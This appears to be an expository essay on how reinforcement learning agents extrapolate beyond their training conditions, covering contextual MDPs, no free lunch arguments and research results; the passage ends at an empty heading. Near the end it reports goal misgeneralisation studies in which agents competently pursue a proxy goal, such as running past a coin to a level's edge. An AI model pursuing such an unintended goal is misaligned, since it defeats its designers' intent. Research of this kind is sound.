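# Inductive Biases for Extrapolation in Reinforcement Learning

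## What extrapolation means for a trained agent, and how to tell which kind a problem poses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real robot's surroundings. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers often train an agent in one set of conditions and use it in another. For example, a four-legged robot may learn to walk in simulation and then have to cross wet grass. If the new conditions lie outside what training covered, the agent must extrapolate.

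Training data alone cannot determine how an agent should act outside the conditions it was trained on. For example, an agent might learn to brake a cart under gravity strengths between 0.5 and 1, where a braking force proportional to gravity works well. Above 1, one rule could keep the force proportional to gravity, while another could hold it constant. Both rules fit the training episodes equally well but give different braking forces at a gravity of 1.5. Which one the agent follows depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. The bias may come from the structure of the neural network, the training method, or an assumption an engineer deliberately built in.

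Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the hard cases need "stronger inductive biases targeted towards specific types of extrapolation". They thought it unlikely that any general-purpose algorithm could handle every type, and cited the no free lunch theorems, by which a method that does better on some problems does worse on others. They also asked researchers working on extrapolation to say openly that their methods contain a bias, analyse rigorously how it helps, and discuss when it may hurt, such as in a setting where the right extrapolation follows a different rule.

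*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) described a disagreement over what agents need in order to generalise. Many researchers held that agents would recombine familiar parts reliably only with specially designed machinery, such as graphs or modules that mirror the grammar of a sentence. Others had reported strong generalisation without such machinery. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other because "generalisation" covers problems of very different difficulty, so the first step is to identify which kind of problem an agent faces.

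### Policies, contexts and the generalisation gap

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Where episodes have no fixed end, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less, which keeps the sum finite. Often the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

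A single MDP describes one version of the environment, such as a cart on a particular floor under a particular gravity. To describe training in some versions and testing in others, researchers use the contextual MDP, a family of MDPs with shared actions, one for each value of a context c. The context is the seed, label or set of parameters that fixes one version. It can affect the transitions, the rewards, the starting states and what the agent observes. Kirk and colleagues include the context in the full state, written (s, c), and require the transition function to give probability zero to any step that changes c. The context therefore stays constant within an episode and can change only between episodes.

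In OpenAI's Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games, each game is a contextual MDP whose context is the random seed used to generate a level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then measure its return over the full range of levels.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the assumption that context stays constant within an episode. A robot that leaves a paved footpath to let a pedestrian pass meets a new friction level mid-episode, and its own actions drain its battery. Biedenkapp wants to separate factors that the environment imposes from those that the agent drives. This seems right as a description of the world, but a constant context is more practical for sorting test problems, because each episode then corresponds to exactly one point in the space of possible conditions, and one can check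 whether training covered that point.

An experimenter picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. Zero-shot generalisation is performance in the test contexts without training on them. The agent may still adapt within a single episode, since Kirk and colleagues let the policy depend on the episode's full history so far. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that adapts this way. A neural network compresses the transitions so far in the current episode into an estimate of the context and passes it to the policy. At the first step there are no transitions to use, so the policy starts without information about the context, and the estimate improves as transitions accumulate.

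The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = average return in the training contexts − average return in the test contexts

A large gap means that much of the agent's skill didn't carry over from training to testing, but a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agent performs well in testing. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy will probably have a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

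Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) show in *KAGE-Bench* how an average can mislead. They trained a standard image-reading agent on a two-dimensional platform game, then changed how the game looked but not its physics or rewards. Under altered brightness, contrast and similar filters, the agent still covered most of the course, with distance down 11.7%, but its success rate at finishing fell from 0.83 to 0.11. In some other pairs of settings, the return gap was small only because the agent failed in both.

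### Classifying a problem

The vocabulary above supports a fairly mechanical procedure.

1. List the factors of variation. A factor is one dimension of the context. For a self-driving car Kirk and colleagues name the weather, the time of day, the location and the goal of the journey, among others. In small simulators the list is short. Packer and colleagues, in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), varied three factors in CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright: the force of each push, the length of the pole and its mass.

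2. Mark each factor as ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal factor has ordered values, like gravity or the number of blocks on a table, and every continuous factor is ordinal. A cardinal factor is a bare set of alternatives, like colour schemes or game modes. Numerical labels do not make a factor ordinal. One of the benchmark factors in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) takes the values +1 and −1, where −1 reverses the effect of the agent's actions. There is nothing halfway between the two.

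3. Say what each factor changes: the observations, the starting states, the dynamics (how actions lead to new states) or the reward. For the car, lighting changes the observations, the city changes the starting states, the road surface changes the dynamics and the destination changes the reward. A factor can do several of these at once. Rain blurs the camera and also makes the road slippery.

4. Write down the values that training covered, and which factors varied together. An agent that drove in rain only in Paris and at night only in Berlin has met rain, night and both cities, but never a rainy night anywhere.

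5. Place each test context. If training covered every factor's value and also the combination, the agent only has to interpolate. If training covered each value separately but never the combination, the case is combinatorial interpolation. If at least one factor takes a value outside those that training covered, the case is extrapolation over that factor, and one should name the factor.

Whether the agent's ideal behaviour changes depends on what the factor changes. When only the observations vary, the underlying task stays the same and the agent has to learn to ignore the variation. When the dynamics or the reward vary, the right action may change too, and the agent needs some way to detect the change. Irpan and Song's *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes that, in any fair benchmark, a single policy should be optimal across all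 training and test tasks. A benchmark that sends a delivery robot to different addresses fails this condition if the robot can't observe the address, because no single policy can then be optimal for every address.

Biedenkapp gives a minimal example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that cannot see the context cannot tell which action is better, however long it trains. But if it remembers its first reward, it can infer the context and choose correctly for the rest of the episode, which is one reason memory matters in a policy. So before blaming an agent for failing to extrapolate, one should check that it had access to the information it needed.

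Benchmarks cover the four kinds of change unevenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the starting states, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues say this is largely because recolouring a scene or rearranging its objects takes less engineering effort than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

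The last of the five steps is now fairly routine in experiments on physical parameters. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* samples 20 contexts for training, 20 for evaluation inside the chosen ranges and 20 for evaluation outside them, and reports an average return for each set. For language instructions, *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a split of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written commands. The training and test tasks in this split differ in how they combine the factors of each level, a design the paper credits to Kirk and colleagues.

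### The friction and gravity example

Kirk and colleagues illustrate their categories with a simulator that has two factors, friction and gravity. Both are ordinal and both change the dynamics. Training covers two strips of conditions:

- friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with gravity always at 1;
- gravity anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with friction always at 1.

If friction is plotted against gravity, the training contexts form an L shape along two edges of a square. The agent has trained with friction of 0.5 and with gravity of 0.5, but never with both in the same episode. At least one factor was 1 in every episode, so the agent could not learn that the two can vary independently.

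The survey contains two definitions of combinatorial interpolation, which give different results on this example. The first counts a test context if it lies outside the training set but inside the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the set of all their weighted averages, or the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The second, which comes with the worked example, counts a test context if training covered its friction value and its gravity value separately but not together. That gives the product of the trained ranges, which is the whole square where friction and gravity each run from 0.5 to 1.

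Kirk and colleagues give the examples (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), with friction first. Both lie in the square but outside the hull. In every training context, one factor equals 1 and the other is at least 0.5, so friction plus gravity is at least 1.5. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training contexts, so its sum is also at least 1.5, while the two examples have sums of 1.0 and 1.4. The hull is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), which covers exactly half of the square.

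| Test context (friction, gravity) | Sum | By the product of ranges | By the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | interpolation | interpolation |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | combinatorial interpolation | combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 1.4 | combinatorial interpolation | extrapolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | combinatorial interpolation | extrapolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | extrapolation over friction | extrapolation |
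| (1.1, 1.5) | 2.6 | extrapolation over both factors | extrapolation |

The product of ranges is the better definition. It agrees with the survey's examples and with the plain meaning of "familiar values in an unfamiliar combination". It also works for cardinal factors, such as game modes, which can't be averaged and so have no meaningful hull. For these, Kirk and colleagues themselves use a list of the values seen in training. Ndir and colleagues read the protocol similarly. They define interpolation and extrapolation by the limits of the training values, and they allow a test context to extrapolate along one dimension while interpolating along another, which only makes sense if each factor is checked separately.

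The hull distinguishes between some test contexts that the square does not. The context (0.8, 0.8) lies midway between (0.6, 1) and (1, 0.6), both of which the agent met in training, so a policy that blends its responses to those two might perform adequately. No blend of training contexts gives (0.5, 0.5), so that context can require something quite different of the agent, even though both test contexts are labelled "combinatorial interpolation".

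Under either definition, the label also depends on how one lists the factors. A block sliding across a level floor slows down at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times gravity. In training, that product runs from 0.5 to 1. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, and the block slides much further than any block did in training. If the engineer had listed "rate of slowing" as a factor, the same test would count as extrapolation. A list of factors is a claim about which quantities matter, and anyone who classifies a problem should be ready to defend that claim.

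How the engineer samples the training contexts also determines which kinds of generalization can be tested. Packer and colleagues sampled each parameter uniformly and independently from a range around its default value. If friction and gravity are sampled this way, the training contexts cover every region of the square formed by the two ranges. The hull and the product of ranges are then the same, and the only unseen combinations within them lie in small gaps between samples. Combinatorial interpolation arises only when factors vary together in training or some pairings are left out.

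### How hard each kind is

Kirk and colleagues, who follow earlier work by Ke and colleagues here, rank the kinds of test roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest:

- interpolation along an ordinal factor, such as gravity of 0.7 after training below 0.6 and above 0.8;
- interpolation along a cardinal factor, which means a familiar value in an unfamiliar combination, such as a known colour on a known shape that never had that colour;
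- extrapolation along an ordinal factor, such as gravity of 1.5 after training up to 1;
- extrapolation along a cardinal factor, such as a game mode that never appeared in training.

A test also gets harder as more factors take untrained values or form untrained combinations. It gets easier if training covered a wider range of values for a factor, even when the test values lie outside that range. For example, an agent that has handled two, three and four blocks has a better chance with six than one that has only seen three. Training in more contexts helps too, but more training steps in the same contexts help only up to a point. The ranking doesn't include unseen combinations of two ordinal factors, such as friction and gravity both at 0.5. These presumably belong between ordinal interpolation and ordinal extrapolation, since the combination is new but each value is within its trained range.

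Kirk and colleagues saw no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning methods to produce correct behaviour at values that training never covered. They thought success would need something extra, such as transfer from related environments, adaptation during the episode or a strong inductive bias.

Linguists and cognitive scientists call two of these abilities systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and productivity, the ability to go beyond the length seen in training. Kirk and colleagues illustrate both with a block-stacking agent. Combinatorial interpolation tests whether the agent can build new arrangements from blocks it knows how to stack, which would show systematicity. Extrapolation over an ordinal factor tests whether it can build with more blocks than it had in training, which would show productivity. Productivity is therefore the harder of the two on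 the ranking above. Systematicity, also called combinatorial generalisation, comes in degrees. Hill and colleagues note that even human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic, and they prefer to ask how far an agent's behaviour follows the structure that language implies.

Researchers do not measure the two equally often. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) finds that productivity is the only criterion widely used across different tasks, and that most others are specific to one task. It also notes that an agent can generalise systematically without going beyond the training lengths. An agent that recombines parts well can therefore fail a benchmark that contains only longer tasks, and the failure gives little indication of which ability was missing.

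The results of Cherepanov and colleagues suggest treating the ranking as a first guess. Their game lets an experimenter change one visual factor at a time, so each result can be attributed to a single factor. Averaged over the tests of each type, the agent's success rate fell by 86.8% (as a share of its training value) for image filters, 53.3% for backgrounds, and 21.1% for changes to the character's appearance. Individual tests did not always follow the ranking. An agent trained on one background image and tested on another lost only 9.6% of its success rate, even though this is extrapolation along a cardinal factor, supposedly the hardest kind. Extrapolation along an ordinal factor, from normal brightness to another level, reduced the success rate by 95.6%.

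Cherepanov and colleagues used a single game and selected their test pairs to show a range of gaps, so the averages don't show how often each kind of failure happens elsewhere. The individual comparisons do show that the type of factor alone does not determine the difficulty, which also depends on how strongly a change disturbs what the agent relies on and how varied its training was. The same new background colours removed 98.9% of the agent's success when it had trained only on a black background, but 18.8% when it had trained on red, green and blue backgrounds.

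### Why random seeds hide the difference

This sorting is impossible when the only thing an experimenter can set in an environment is a random seed. In the survey's catalogue, 21 of the 55 environments, including Procgen, used seeds of this kind in some form. The seed determines the layout, obstacles, enemies and scenery, but the experimenter sees only the number. The level generated by seed 18 is no more similar to seed 17's than to seed 4,000's, so the experimenter can't specify ranges of values for training or hold out particular combinations for testing.

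An experimenter can vary only how many seeds to train on: one, a few hundred, or all except a held-out sample. Kirk and colleagues observe that the last option tests little beyond whether the agent memorised its levels. Training on a few hundred seeds makes the test more demanding, but the test levels are a mix. Some will resemble training levels, some will recombine familiar elements, and some may contain a value that no training level had. The score is a weighted average over these three groups, and the experimenter knows neither the weights nor the separate scores. Suppose a new method gains ten points on unfamiliar combinations and loses ten on unfamiliar values, and the two groups are equally common. The total does not change, so the experimenter concludes that the method does nothing. This is a serious defect for research on targeted inductive biases, because such a bias ought to help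 on some levels and hurt on others.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) report in *C-Procgen* that Procgen gives users limited control over its levels. Apart from the seed, users can choose between an easy and a hard mode, but some levels in easy mode are harder than some in hard mode. They also cannot set the number of lanes the character has to cross in the game Leaper. Tan and colleagues rewrote the code to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, including agent speed, map size and rewards.

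Seeds are still useful because they are often the only practical way to produce many different layouts, and an agent that trains on too few layouts tends to memorise them. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture, with seeds for the fine detail and explicit controls for the factors under study. MiniHack, a grid-world toolkit, works this way, letting a researcher specify an entire level by hand or fix some parts and have the software generate the rest. A good test also needs a standard evaluation protocol. Tan and colleagues list the lack of one among the limits of their own software, and they warn that its many adjustable parameters may make results from different studies hard to compare.

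## Why no single method can handle every kind of extrapolation

The friction and gravity simulator shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the agent has to set a braking force, and the correct force depends only on friction and gravity. In every training context at least one of the two equals 1, and neither is ever higher. Here are three rules that the agent might learn:

- friction times gravity;
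- friction plus gravity minus 1;
- the smaller of the two.

With friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1, all three rules give 0.7. They also agree in every other training context, so each earns a perfect training score. With friction and gravity both at 0.5, a context not covered in training, they give 0.25, 0 and 0.5. The table shows how far off the agent's force would be there, depending on which rule it learned and which rule is true.

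| Rule the agent learned | Error if the product is true | Error if the sum minus 1 is true | Error if the smaller value is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction times gravity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Friction plus gravity minus 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The smaller of the two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The product looks like the safe choice, since it is never off by more than 0.25. But that is only because the list stops at three rules. Take the rule

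force = friction + gravity − 1 + k × (1 − friction) × (1 − gravity),

where k is any number. The last term vanishes whenever either factor equals 1, so every value of k fits the training contexts perfectly. Setting k to 0 gives the sum rule and setting it to 1 gives the product. At (0.5, 0.5) the force comes out as k/4, so for any force one cares to name, some k produces it. No choice is safe against all of them. More episodes from the same training contexts would not help, and neither would a bigger network. A physicist would pick the product for a sliding block, but she would be drawing on knowledge from outside the episodes.

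Success at one kind of extrapolation is also weak evidence of success at another. At a friction of 1.5 and a gravity of 1, the product and the sum rule both give 1.5, while taking the smaller value gives 1. If the product is the correct rule, an agent that learned the sum rule passes this test of extrapolation over friction but fails on the unseen combination of friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5.

### Counting the rules that fit

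The no free lunch theorems generalize this point. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a problem has n possible inputs and k possible answers to each, and a learner sees the correct answers for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k answers, so exactly k^(n−m) rules fit what the learner saw. For any one unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each possible answer, so the training data favour no answer over any other.

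Their worked example has 19 inputs, numbered 0 to 18, and 19 possible answers with the same numbers. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does 0 go to? Most people would guess 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer for 0. One of the odder ones is

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product of brackets is zero at all three observed inputs, but for an input of 0 the rule gives 9.

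Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small class of rules, because a small class is less likely to fit the data by accident. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this advice doesn't determine which small class to choose. The straight lines in their example form a class of 361 rules (19 slopes times 19 intercepts). So do the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², which include the odd rule above. If the truth is the straight line, a learner restricted to those cubics does badly on most samples, and the reverse holds if the truth is the cubic. The feeling that straight lines are the natural choice comes from the reader and not from the data, even though the class of cubics looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the three observations. A preference for low-degree polynomials is also unreliable in general, since it fails badly on the rule "round down to the nearest ten", which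 is just as easy to describe.

The counting argument also applies to meta-learning, where a learner uses experience to find out which assumptions work. If we treat each whole problem as a single data point, then after the learner has seen the full solutions to m problems, every possible solution to the next problem is still equally common among the sequences of problems consistent with those solutions. Past success therefore supports an assumption only if new problems resemble the old ones, which is another assumption.

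Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population follows one fixed rule from birth, and each day it survives only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that answer those inputs correctly. If the original population was an even sample of all possible rules, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same rate as random guessing. Selection can spread a useful bias that some creatures already had, but only if the population starts as an uneven sample of the rules.

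### What an assumption buys

A good assumption eliminates most candidate rules before training starts. Suppose friction, gravity and force can each take ten values, so friction and gravity form a grid of 100 contexts. Training covers one full row and one full column of the grid, which is the L shape again, with 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 contexts. A rule can assign any of the ten forces to each of the 81 unseen contexts, so 10^81 rules fit the training data.

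Now assume that the rule is additive: friction contributes one amount, gravity contributes another, and the force is their total. Write f(i, j) for the correct force at the i-th friction value and the j-th gravity value, and let training cover every context where i or j is 1. Then

f(i, j) = f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1).

Every term on the right comes from a training context, so 19 contexts determine the force in all 100. The share of contexts needed for training shrinks quickly as the number of factors grows. Five factors with ten values each make 100,000 contexts. An additive rule requires one baseline context and, for each factor, nine contexts that change only that factor, or 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 in total. The agent could in principle act correctly in all 100,000 contexts after training in fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

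The choice of training contexts also has to suit the assumption. Suppose training pairs each of the five lowest friction values with each of the five lowest gravity values, and does the same for the five highest. That makes 50 contexts, well over 19, but they still don't determine the additive rule. Adding 3 to the contribution of every low friction value and subtracting 3 from the contribution of every low gravity value leaves all 50 training forces the same, but raises the force for low friction with high gravity by 3.

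If the assumption is false, the error does not show up in training. When the true rule is the product of friction and gravity, an additive rule fitted to the L shape is off by (1 − friction) × (1 − gravity), which is zero in every training context, 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5) and 4 at (3, 3). An engineer who assumed additivity after taking logarithms would get the product rule instead, and the same 19 contexts would determine it completely. Both assumptions reduce the data needed by the same amount and fit the training data equally well, so the engineer needs some knowledge of the system to choose between them.

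### When similar environments share a good policy

So far the agent has made one choice per context, but in most reinforcement learning problems it makes a long series of choices. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how similar environments must be for a policy to carry over between them in such problems. The agent trains and tests on environments from the same distribution, so it doesn't even have to extrapolate in the strict sense.

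In their setting an episode lasts H steps and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. All environments share the same states and actions, and a list of d numbers describes each pair of state and action. Two quantities measure how far the environments differ. The reward for the same action in the same state may differ by at most ξ_r between any two environments, and the probabilities of the next state may differ by at most ξ_tr (in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). A classical result, the Simulation Lemma, then limits how much any policy's expected return can change from one environment to another:

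change in return ≤ H × ξ_r + H × ξ_tr.

If environments have 100-step episodes, identical transitions and rewards that differ by at most 0.0001 per step, no policy's return differs by more than 0.01 between them. The agent can solve one environment and use the resulting policy in all of them. The interesting cases start when the differences are around 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, because 100 differences of 0.01 can add up to the entire return.

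Malik and colleagues then add a requirement that should help. Their Weak Proximity condition requires the environments to be similar in the sense above, and also requires a single deterministic policy whose return from the starting state is within α of the best possible in every environment. When α = 0, one policy is optimal in every environment, which is what Irpan and Song asked of a fair benchmark.

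It is not enough. Malik and colleagues prove that for any k ≥ 3 there is a distribution of environments with all of the following properties:

- the transitions are deterministic and the same in every environment (ξ_tr = 0), and the rewards differ only by an amount of order 1/H;
- one policy is exactly optimal from the starting state in every environment (α = 0);
- every single environment has an optimal linear policy, meaning one that scores each action by a weighted sum of its d numbers, and a known algorithm finds such a policy with at most on the order of |A| × H^k queries, where |A| is the number of actions.

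Even so, any algorithm needs at least on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. A query means trying one action in one state. The bound holds even if the algorithm can jump to any state and sampling new environments doesn't count as a query.

The proof uses a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has 2^50 paths, over a thousand trillion. Any one environment is easy to solve, but the resulting policy may not work in all of them. Reward differences between environments of order 1/H, where H is the number of steps, are enough to hide the shared policy among the paths, so finding it requires searching essentially all of them. Malik and colleagues prove the same bound for environments with identical rewards and slightly different transitions.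 They also rule out a popular shortcut, learning a representation that gives similar states the same description. If such a representation would make generalisation easy, learning it takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be within α of the best possible return from every state, not only from the starting state. Suppose a robot works in many warehouses. Under Weak Proximity, one route from the loading dock is good in all of them, but a robot that strays from the route may need a different way back in each. Under Strong Proximity, one set of directions is good in every warehouse, wherever the robot is.

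This is enough for a simple algorithm that builds a policy one action at a time. At each step, the algorithm samples some environments and tries every action in each. To the immediate reward it adds an estimate, accurate to within β, of the best return still available from the next state, and it keeps the action with the highest average. Under Weak Proximity this average can mislead, because a state may look excellent when every environment has some good continuation from it but no continuation is good in all of them. Under Strong Proximity a single policy can achieve nearly the whole average. For deterministic transitions that all environments share, Malik and colleagues prove that with

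n = (H² / ε²) × log(2H|A| / δ)

sampled environments per step, the policy's average return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ε + 3αH + 3βH below the best possible. With two actions, 50 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about two million. That is a lot of environments, but the cost grows polynomially with the length of the episode instead of exponentially. The size of the reward differences doesn't appear in the bound at all. Having the same good action in every state matters here, and having similar rewards does not.

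Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is several steps from practical use, since few real environments are deterministic and share all their states. Their negative result describes a deliberately constructed worst case, and ordinary families of tasks may be much easier. It does show that assuming the environments are similar and that one policy works for all of them is not enough to guarantee anything. Strong Proximity is also an assumption about the environments, and an engineer would need some reason to believe it holds.

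### The uncertainty that training leaves behind

An agent that can't know which rule is true could still try one answer, watch what happens and switch if the answer was wrong. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard reinforcement learning doesn't produce this behaviour, even when test contexts come from the same distribution as training contexts.

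Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing from FashionMNIST, a standard image collection, and has to name the item. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture. In training, the best policy is to name the correct label on the first guess, which an agent can learn to do for a limited set of pictures. An agent trained with DQN, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, either guessed a new picture correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination, starting with the most likely. All three agents performed equally well in training,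 so their training results gave no basis for preferring the two variants.

Suppose, for illustration, that given all the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1, and that the episode stops after 20 guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 20 points whenever the picture is something else, for an expected return of −8. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely expects 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5. An agent that can't remember which labels it has tried should choose at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive that the best probabilities are proportional to the square root of each label's probability. In this example, that gives an expected return of about −1.7, still far better than always answering "shirt".

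Ghosh and colleagues' general account starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs that the environment might be. Training data rule out some of these MDPs and change the probabilities of the rest. At test time, the agent is in effect acting in an MDP drawn from this updated distribution, without being told which one. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" means that part of the state is hidden only because the agent lacks knowledge. If the real environment was drawn from the prior, a policy's expected test return equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, so the best policy there also generalises best.

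The best policy therefore generally needs memory, as it did in Biedenkapp's example, and it may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. Reading the map is the better strategy in every training zoo, but if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose techniques for adding randomness, such as rewarding the agent for varied actions, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent should be in each situation.

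Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives high probability. They tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps in earlier work, using the usual 200 training levels for each. LEEP scored higher on test levels than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in three games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, but LEEP's did not. Averaging the four policies instead of keeping each one's high-probability actions gave worse results, so the way LEEP combines policies is itself an inductive bias.

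Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a better representation or a better network architecture can't fully solve the problem. This is right as long as several possibilities remain after training. They also note that the difficulty disappears if one policy is optimal in every remaining MDP, and a correct assumption can make that true. An agent that assumes an additive rule has no uncertainty left after 19 well-chosen contexts. An agent that starts with the three braking rules as possibilities can test one and adjust, if it gets a second chance. In either case, someone has to supply the list of possibilities, because the counting argument shows that it can't come from the data.

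### What happens when nobody chooses the bias

An agent has a bias even if its engineer builds in no assumptions. The best-known example is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent typically ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The coin still had some influence, since the agent picked it up somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

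As with the three braking rules, there is an ambiguity, but here it is in what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this arises only if training is varied enough to teach real skills and some substitute goal correlates with the true one in training but not in testing. They argue that nearly every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm favour.

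Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in it. Small changes to the training data aren't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

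In another maze, the agent's target was a yellow line. When then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, which means it had learned colour more than shape. By contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 learned a second goal after the first. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Both teams used PPO to train agents that took images as input. The yellow gem result rests on one pair of objects, so it may reflect how much that yellow stood out, but it is still a reason not to expect a standard agent to have a fixed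 preference.

Brown and Young also show that the accidental bias has some structure. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the agent should usually choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Training did not require this consistency, since agents trained without distractor objects had never had to choose between two objects.

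Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's score to a fixed target, and the increase is divided among the goal's features according to how strongly each one stands out to the network.

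Suppose the target is 10 and all features stand out equally. Training on a red cross gives red 5 and cross 5. When the agent next trains on a red ring, the score starts at 5 because red already has value, and the remaining 5 splits into 2.5 for red and 2.5 for ring. The agent ends up with red at 7.5, cross at 5 and ring at 2.5, so it prefers a cross to the ring it saw last. Reversing the order would make it prefer the ring. Two agents trained on the same two tasks in different orders would therefore make opposite choices between a ring and a cross of the same colour.

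Brown and Young's full model has 57 parameters and covers 298 agents, including some that trained with distractor objects. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order matters in particular cases but accounts for little of the total variation. These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent. They give some hope that engineers could forecast an accidental bias, but forecasting a bias would not by itself let them produce the one they want.

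### Do real problems share a single bias?

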